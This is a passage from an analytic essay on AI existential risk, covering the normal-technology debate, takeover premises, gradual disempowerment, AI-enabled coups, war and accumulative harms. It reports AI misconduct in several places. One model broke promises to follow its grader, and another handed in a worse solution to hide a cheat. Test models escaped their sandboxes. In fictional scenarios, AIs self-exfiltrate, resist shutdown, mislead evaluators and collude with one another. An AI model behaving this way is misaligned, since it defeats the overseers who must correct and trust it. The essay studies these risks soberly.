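"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that institutions adapt because unsafe products often fail. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper predicts that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring and limits on access. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, even very capable systems would lack two obvious routes to power.

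The essay argues against takeover scenarios but leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap. Companies that sell unsafe cars lose customers, but armed forces in a conflict may face pressure to use unsafe systems.

### The exchange with the AI 2027 team

Alexander argues that the most eager users will determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In AI 2027 the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have the skills to use new systems immediately and face little regulation.

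Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that instant access is different from deep use. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

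These figures don't refute Alexander's point about AI companies. Huxiu reports that by September 2026 AI was also writing 80 to 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Google DeepMind, where AI wrote a similar share, found no significant speed-up, so even very fast adoption need not bring equally fast results. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI belongs with past technologies.

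The two sides also differ on what their main disagreement is. Alexander thinks it is whether AI will come to improve itself, and he says progress can be smooth and still dangerously fast. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss self-improvement in their original essay, because they think better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. In a footnote to the guide they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

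In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the AI 2027 writers published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies built and deployed such systems within the next decade. They think strong AGI can't be developed in the laboratory alone and needs slow feedback from the real world, whereas the AI 2027 writers expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. All five regarded misalignment as an unsolved problem and a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous.

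### Three stages

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues, in their study for RAND, distinguish three stages:

- a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it;
- people deploy it in widely used products and ways of working;
- society changes, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

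Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first used electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads almost instantly and very capable systems might help deploy themselves.

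Past rates of technology adoption are less useful for predicting catastrophes from AI than for predicting its effects on jobs. An AI system changes the labour market only when many employers use it, but a single user might be enough for an attack with a pathogen, and a takeover could begin inside the company that built the system. The slow spread of electrification's benefits through the economy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm one early user of AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a bioterrorist would still need dangerous materials and equipment, so controls on those would work with or without AI. We cannot tell from past rates of adoption whether such defences outside the AI system would also hold against a misaligned superintelligence.

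## How do AI systems take control in takeover scenarios?

Takeover scenarios share an outline. A company builds a very capable AI system, and training gives it aims that nobody intended. Because power helps achieve almost any aim, the system seeks it. The system behaves well while people could still stop it, and takes control once they can't. Each step depends on a separate premise, and many critics accept some premises and reject others.

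### From Good to Bostrom

Takeover scenarios start from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that the first machine able to start an intelligence explosion would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He mentioned that condition only briefly. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that one would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

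In a 1993 essay quoted in *Beyond human control* (2025), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it would have plenty of time to find advice that seems helpful to them but leads to its release.

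Good's deadline passed without such a machine, and Vinge's 30 years ran out in 2023. These failures are evidence against their timing, but only weak evidence about what a superhuman machine would do. Neither writer explained in any detail why it would turn against people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an explanation of AI takeover in a 2012 paper and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) restates its two parts. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a brilliant system could have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. *Instrumental convergence* holds that some intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help achieve nearly any final goal. In Bostrom's takeover story, people build an AI that becomes good at improving itself,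 prepares in secret, and then acts openly.

### Capable systems

The scenario assumes that companies will be able, and will want, to build systems that plan and act in the world better than people do. It isn't obvious that an intelligent system must have aims. Tarsney notes that a language model on its own is not much of an agent, but developers can make it part of one. A user sets an objective, the model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports the results to the model. Such agents can replace paid labour, so companies have a strong reason to build them even if a capable system doesn't have to be an agent. Companies already run them in large numbers.

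An AI system that is good at paid work may not be good at seizing power. Seizing power would take detailed knowledge of how particular governments, firms and armies behave, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can acquire only through slow feedback from the real world. A system that can finish a week's worth of programming has shown its ability in a field where computers can check much of the work. It couldn't practise real takeovers thousands of times and have each attempt scored, although it might learn a good deal from history and simulations.

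### Unintended aims

Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a system for something easier to measure. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong goal from it. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

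In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes these cases and doubts that they support takeover scenarios. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. For a takeover, a system has to care so little about human control, or so much about something else, that it would accept disempowering everyone. Thorstad argues that many of the examples involve very simple agents, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

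A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model can understand what people want and still do something else. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a *grader*, usually another program, scores the results. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues high scores behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

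They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor. This is how often they broke the promise:

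| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied between sets.

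These results weaken Thorstad's reply. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what a model will say about an imaginary case, and the late version of o3 broke promises that it evidently understood. But breaking a promise during a coding task is very different from accepting the end of human control. These versions also had not gone through the safety training that companies give models before release. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect a further aim, such as avoiding modification. The usual takeover story requires an aim beyond the next score. But Højmark and colleagues think that even a model that wanted only approval might, in the extreme, try to seize control of the grading.

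### Power as a means to almost any aim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order, because it can't fetch coffee if it's switched off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem based on a counting argument. Suppose an AI system can end up in one of four states: switched off, or running in one of three different ways. If we know nothing about its aims, each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, so the chance that it most values being switched off is one in four. With 99 ways of running, the chance is one in 100. In the general version, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the choice that closes them off.

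Thorstad objects with a thought experiment that adds a place called Dreamland, which the system can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains 900 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. By the same count, about nine in ten systems would go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But any sensible system would probably see that 900 ways of counting sheep are much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what a system will choose, and the count no longer shows that it would avoid being switched off.

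Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- power would help agents with many different aims;
- agents with many different aims are likely to pursue power;
- they are likely to pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the last claim leads to a takeover. Thorstad says money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good reply to the argument that AI will take over just because power is useful. It is less reassuring about a system without such scruples, and whether AI will have them depends on what it learns in training.

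Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He argues that power is useful more often than not to an agent whose aims are drawn at random and who always picks the plan with the best expected result by its own standards. But the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If a system could have either a large data centre or the trust of a head of state, nobody could say which gave it more power without knowing what it wanted. The agent's choice is easier to predict when one option offers nearly absolute power, because an agent that controls almost everything can bring about almost any result. The premise is therefore more reliable for a system that is close to having that much power than for the limited systems researchers can test today.

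### Concealment while weak

Bostrom called the change from good behaviour to attack a *treacherous turn*. A system has reason to plan one if it cares about what happens after its present task and expects people to retrain or switch off any system with the wrong aims. It also has to recognise when people are watching. EA Crux Project's *Rapid AI Takeover* distinguishes the point at which a system can resist being changed from the point at which it can take what it wants by force. A system might stop pretending at the earlier point, when people still have some chance of defeating it.

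Systems that hide their aims badly should appear before systems that hide them well, so developers ought to get some warning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was concealing a cheat on one task rather than a long-term plan. Developers can sometimes catch such concealment, as they did here, but the known cases don't show how many others went unnoticed.

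Warning signs that an AI is seeking power are useful only if the response to them removes that aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that punishing the power-seeking people notice could reward power-seeking that is harder to notice. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that such training might teach a model what graders reward in one setting without changing its preferences.

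Tests can also miss bad behaviour when a model isn't deceiving anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work for long periods that took unwanted actions its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. When the company replayed some of these cases with new monitoring, it caught considerably more of the actions and judged the ones it still missed to be minor.

The premise is hard to refute, because an honest model and a patient dishonest one would both behave well in a test. The o3 experiment suggests a partial way around this. If invented documents give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader, a model that follows its developers should behave differently from one that follows the grader. But a model that recognised the documents as invented could still behave as the researchers hoped.

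### Action once resistance would fail

The last step in a takeover scenario requires an AI system, or a group of them, that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* describes two routes: gradually accumulating economic and social power, or quickly devising a plan to destroy humanity. It also reports the complaint that few concrete scenarios seem plausible. People control the power stations, factories and armies at the start, and a system has to take control of these, or of substitutes, before anyone reacts.

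Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, reply that the lack of a convincing plan proves little. Someone playing against the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison works if skill mostly decides the contest. But chess players start with equal forces, and even the best program loses to a good player if it starts with few enough pieces. The argument therefore depends on how the AI gets the resources it needs to win, which the detailed scenarios try to explain.

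Recent failures at OpenAI are relevant to whether people can contain a capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) discusses one of them. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company's monitors detected it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the model was in a training run and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

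In an earlier, more serious case in July, OpenAI was testing models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards reduced, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

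These incidents are good evidence that the barriers around a model can fail, but much weaker evidence of power-seeking. A model trying only to finish its task might also use whatever access it found, and the published accounts of the September incident don't attribute a larger aim to the model. People also noticed, stopped the work and resumed it eleven days later, whereas a takeover requires that they be unable to stop it. Their success against this model doesn't show that they could stop one that anticipated their response. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this works only on computers the company controls, and in many takeover stories the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

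### Fast or slow, one system or many

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system takes over or many do, and what went wrong in training. Sudden improvement favours a single system because it gives rivals less time to catch up than gradual improvement does. For example, if AI makes research 50 times faster, a company one month ahead of its rivals has a lead worth about four years of ordinary research. In some of the slowest scenarios, such as Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* and accounts of gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes control.

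Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a fast-moving story with one main AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, has several main AIs.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A jump in ability during one overnight run | Superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, global treaty by December |
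| Systems | One | Two misaligned allies and an aligned rival |
| Training | Produces aims nobody chose | Succeeds at one company and fails at others |
| Ending | Human extinction | Humanity survives with a quarter of space |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form its developers can't read, and it concludes that it could get more of what it wants without them. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, then gathers money, computers and human helpers. Later it releases an engineered disease, and people give it more and more resources because they need its help with treatments. Eventually it no longer needs people, and humanity dies out.

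Yudkowsky and Soares invented the details of their story about an AI called Sable and are confident only in the ending. They attribute Sable's unintended aims to the way companies train AI, which selects for results and leaves the system's preferences largely to chance. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and whose descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. The analogy makes unintended aims plausible, but it doesn't show that they would be extreme enough to lead to a takeover. The scenario also depends heavily on Sable gaining its lead before any other AI can match it.

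Veld's scenario removes that advantage. He started from AI 2027 and made two main changes. The leading company, OpenBrain, has two American rivals only a month behind it, and OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects to be found out, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it. China's leading model, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with Agent-4. The American government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 sides with the humans, but Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous to human scientists. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

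By then copies of Agent-4 exist elsewhere, and it offers itself to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. It gains control of weapons in those countries, partly because frightened leaders hand them over. But Agent-4 and China's model, both misaligned, put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, and Elara-3 is improving faster than they are. The three systems agree that China's model will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. They build a new AI to enforce the bargain, which most of the world's leaders know only as an arms control treaty.

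Even if several AI systems check one another, people may not stay in charge. Veld thinks that more companies make it more likely that at least one trains its AI well. An aligned system can also count on human support, and it can tell the truth when it has to prove its intentions. But a misaligned system can break laws and use whichever weapons are hardest to defend against, while an aligned one may have to wait for permission. Close competition also gives companies a reason to spend less on safety.

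The training failures differ as well. One model removes a safety check from software that dispenses medicines because its training rewarded speed, and four people die in a hospital. It knows of the danger and tells nobody, but it is not plotting against anyone. Agent-4 has long-term aims and works to pass them on to its successors. The evidence from o3 fits the hospital model much better than it fits Agent-4.

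The ending also raises the question of what counts as a catastrophe. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three quarters of what it might have had. This could be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, though some readers would consider it a lucky escape. Thorstad notes that a critic could deny that even a future without humans would be catastrophic, for example because wiser beings might replace us.

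Veld thought the treaty could plausibly collapse into world war and a takeover attempt, but he chose the version in which it holds, largely because it was easier to model. He tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and was surprised to finish close to one of the endings of AI 2027. He doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something about the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, found the sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments.

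## How could humanity lose out without an AI takeover?

Even if AI systems never seized power, people could give up their influence bit by bit because AI did each job better or more cheaply. A few people could also use obedient AI to take control of everyone else, or governments could fight a war with weapons that AI helped design. People make the important choices in all these scenarios, so critics usually object that voters, owners and governments would notice the danger and change course.

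### Pursuing what people can measure

A goal is easier to pursue if you can quickly measure progress toward it. In *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano (2019) gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects AI trained by trial and error to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

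Suppose a city uses AI to run its police force and judges it by the number of reported crimes. At first the number falls because there is less crime. Later the AI starts discouraging complaints, because that is easier than preventing burglaries. Officials notice, forbid this and choose a better measure, which works until the AI finds a way around that one. Eventually policing becomes too complicated for officials to tell which measures are sound, so they ask another AI system to choose, which they also have to judge by some measure.

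Christiano thinks the same could happen to companies, investors and lawmakers. Investors in very profitable companies might try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. People really would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

The second half of the essay is closer to a takeover story. A war or serious cyberattack might cause so many automated systems to fail at once that people could not recover. Systems that had been quietly seeking influence would then stop cooperating.

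The first half of Christiano's scenario could happen without AI seeking power, but only if AI becomes better at exploiting bad measures than people are at correcting them. Organisations have always manipulated their performance targets, and auditors, journalists and voters have often caught them. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Auditors could use AI too, but they would need some way to tell whether it was misleading them.

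### When the economy and the state no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how humanity's loss of influence could become permanent. They argue that societies serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because societies need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because societies have always needed that work.

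In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People earn money by being useful and spend it on things they want, so companies supply those things. If AI did most of the work, people would lose this income and, with it, their influence over what companies supply. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Employers could copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They also pay taxes on human labour and must follow safety rules for it, but few such taxes or rules apply to AI. Once people expected AI to take over an occupation, fewer would train for it, and employers would need AI even more.

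In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units a year, and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises output to 2,000 units, but the workers' share falls to 6 per cent. They now receive 120 units, twice as much as before, but their spending has much less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs. If demand from AI companies made land and energy four times as expensive, the workers' 120 units would buy only half as much of either as their 60 units once did.

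Humanity could lose out even if wages rise at first. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

People would still own the machines, at least at first, but ownership might not keep them in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs were also human, the example shows that today's owners could lose out to new ones, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole would lose out to machines.

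*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic version from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends acting mostly at the later steps, such as by making sure people's needs are met. A government could do this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The closest existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway has plenty of oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. A government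 with AI police and AI officials might not need its citizens' taxes or cooperation.

Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an idea that destroyed the people who believed it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most of the world's content, an idea could spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and users could later get unrelated models to act like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. Sydney did little harm and spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so it is only a partial example of culture escaping human control.

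### Would people push back?

People in these scenarios seem to offer little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens it but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, strikes and organised political movements. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, in which case the loss of influence would not be global.

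Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and answer that each can also influence the others for the worse. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Strikes work because employers need workers, and a state with automated surveillance might stop a protest before it grew. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly aimed, and that any country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

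The historical examples don't clearly favour either side. The machine-breakers failed to stop mechanisation, but British workers later won the vote and better conditions while factories still needed them. If that pattern holds, resistance to AI has its best chance early, while people can still withhold something that governments and companies need. The argument about falling behind is also incomplete, because plenty of countries accept slower growth for other goals without being conquered. The argument only works if AI turns an economic lead into a military threat.

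The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation that superintelligence is coming, whether or not it arrives. Those who depend on AI for their living and those who have lost their living to it could become hostile political camps, so resistance might lead to violent conflict instead of a slow decline.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing the income it produces and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard limits on AI mainly as a way to gain time, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to evade it. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

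### Coups that need few people

A few people could also take power deliberately. A coup normally needs a lot of cooperation. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep the government running, so a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could do this work instead, and that a very small group might then seize control even of an established democracy. They describe several ways this could happen:

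- A head of state orders the armed forces to use AI systems that obey the leader personally rather than the law.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to be loyal to them, and the government later puts that model in charge of weapons.
- The leaders of a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup, break into computers and persuade people.

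Better alignment would not prevent a coup, because plotters want AI that does exactly what they ask. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* jokes that if AI took over a country for someone and then handed over the power, it would be a sign that alignment was working. The commenter also argues that a coup would make a takeover by AI itself more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI with force and would have few people left to control it.

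Many people have an interest in preventing an AI-enabled coup. Generals don't want weapons that a president could turn on them, and rival companies, courts and employees would object if they knew what was happening. Davidson and colleagues worry that they might not know, since an AI's secret loyalty could stay hidden until someone used it. They recommend that outside experts inspect models for hidden loyalties, that military AI refuse to help with coups, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. Governments could do most of this without stopping AI development, so they have a better chance of correcting course here than in gradual disempowerment, provided they act before armies rely on AI.

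A successful coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the resulting regime were permanent. Dictators have died, lost wars or lost the support of their own guards, and AI would have to protect a regime from all of these for a very long time. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin gives lasting worldwide totalitarianism a low plausibility rating because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in ordinary authoritarianism seems more likely. Martin's ratings are based on first impressions rather than detailed evidence, but they are useful for comparing scenarios.

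### War and deliberate mass harm

Martin considers war the biggest threat among the types of misuse surveyed. It is moderately plausible and highly severe, and new technology has clearly made wars more destructive in the past.

AI could make war more likely by making delay seem dangerous. A government might think it has an even chance of winning a war today, but only one chance in ten in two years, when its rival will have much better AI. It might then attack now even though it would prefer peace. AI could also speed up weapons research, making war more destructive. And if governments let automated systems decide how to respond to an attack, a false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to check it. In Martin's story "60 Second War", tension between the United States and China over AI and Taiwan leads to an arms race, then an invasion, and finally a war more destructive than a nuclear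 one.

Governments can correct course here as well. They have kept nuclear weapons for decades without fighting a nuclear war with one another, partly because each side expects that the other could strike back. Treaties and direct lines between leaders have also helped. But deterrence depends on each side believing its weapons would survive a first strike, and AI that could find hidden submarines or disable command systems would weaken that belief.

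Small groups are harder to deter than governments. Martin thinks AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks are the most worrying threats in the near term, because much of the work depends on software and AI could let more people do it. Governments could respond by watching everyone more closely, but Martin describes a scenario in which surveillance that was necessary to stop terrorists gradually expands until it supports a totalitarian state.

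A war or an attack would not necessarily kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that killing everyone would be very hard. RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and pandemics a greater threat than the other two.

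The Existential Risk Observatory answers in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that AI would not have to kill everyone quickly, because once it had control it could take as long as it liked. This is a reasonable reply about takeovers, but it doesn't apply if the killers are human. After a war between states, survivors on remote islands would have no superintelligence hunting them and could start to rebuild. A war is more likely to become an existential catastrophe by leaving one permanent tyranny in charge, or by destroying so much that civilisation never recovers, than by killing everyone.

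### When do ordinary harms become an existential threat?

Fraud, job losses and biased decisions caused by AI are serious problems, but no single case threatens humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether many such harms together could. The paper distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *decisive* risk is the possibility that a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or permanent decline. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

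Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust the news and one another. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading programs make financial markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

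A blackout on three continents would be a disaster in any society, but under the accumulative hypothesis, a healthier society would have recovered from it. The most important factor is therefore how the earlier harms affect a society's ability to repair damage.

Damage from AI can accumulate without increasing from year to year if it also weakens the institutions that repair it. Suppose AI causes 5 units of damage every year, and institutions such as courts, regulators and newspapers can repair 6. Nothing builds up. Now suppose the damage also weakens those institutions, so that they can repair half a unit less each year. For the first three years they still repair everything, so someone who counted only unrepaired damage would see nothing wrong. In the fourth year half a unit is left over, and by the end of the tenth year the backlog is 14 units.

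A series of ordinary harms becomes dangerous when it damages society's ability to correct them, and it becomes an existential threat only if nobody can later restore that ability. Falling trust in courts or elections could therefore be more dangerous than a larger financial loss that leaves both intact.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations by replying that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, partly because connected countries shared vaccines and research. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor several parts of society and share the results, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the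 whole banking system. Monitoring would help only if researchers can find the dangerous thresholds before society crosses one.

Martin is more sceptical about this kind of decay, rating it high for plausibility but moderate to low for severity, because there is no obvious path from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe unless very destructive weapons become widely available. Gradual disempowerment is another possible path, and it doesn't require a collapse. The economy could keep growing while people permanently lost any say in what happened next.

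### Futures that are threats only on some values

Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on what people value. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. In some of these futures, people share the world with *uploads*, which are human minds running on computers.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
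| Libertarian utopia | Humans, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because everyone respects property rights |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans and uploads live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes little |
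| Protector god | An AI makes people happier in secret, so that they still feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AI gently replaces humans, who are proud of it as parents are of a gifted child |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps a few unhappy humans |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently blocks superintelligence |
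| Reversion | People give up modern technology and live rather like the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means before they can build superintelligence |

Almost everyone would call the conquerors scenario a catastrophe, but the benevolent dictator scenario is harder to judge. In Tegmark's version, the AI has ended disease, poverty and crime, and it has divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. People can study physics in one sector during the week and spend the weekend at the beach in another. But the AI watches everyone and lets nobody build a rival to it. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might consider this the best future on the list, while someone who thinks humanity should govern itself might consider it a permanent and drastic loss, even though everybody is comfortable.

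The descendants scenario ends in human extinction, yet Thorstad's imagined critic, who would accept wiser beings in our place, could welcome it. In the reversion scenario, no AI harms anyone, but people give up nearly everything that technology might have achieved, including cures for diseases. If that lasted forever, it could also be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

A future that most people like could still be a threat if they had no power to change it. Under the benevolent dictator, people could ask for changes but couldn't force the AI to make them. Their approval would also be weak evidence that the future was good if the AI had shaped what they wanted, and later generations would be bound by a choice they never made. On the other hand, every generation inherits arrangements it didn't choose, and a stable, kind government may be better than leaving people free to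 start another war.

Tegmark (2017, *Superintelligence survey*) urges people to ask what future they want and then try to create it, instead of passively asking what will happen. This makes the twelve stories useful for building normative scenarios, which work back from a desired future. People who disagree about whether a benevolent dictator is desirable would work back from different futures, and a better forecast of AI progress would not settle their disagreement.

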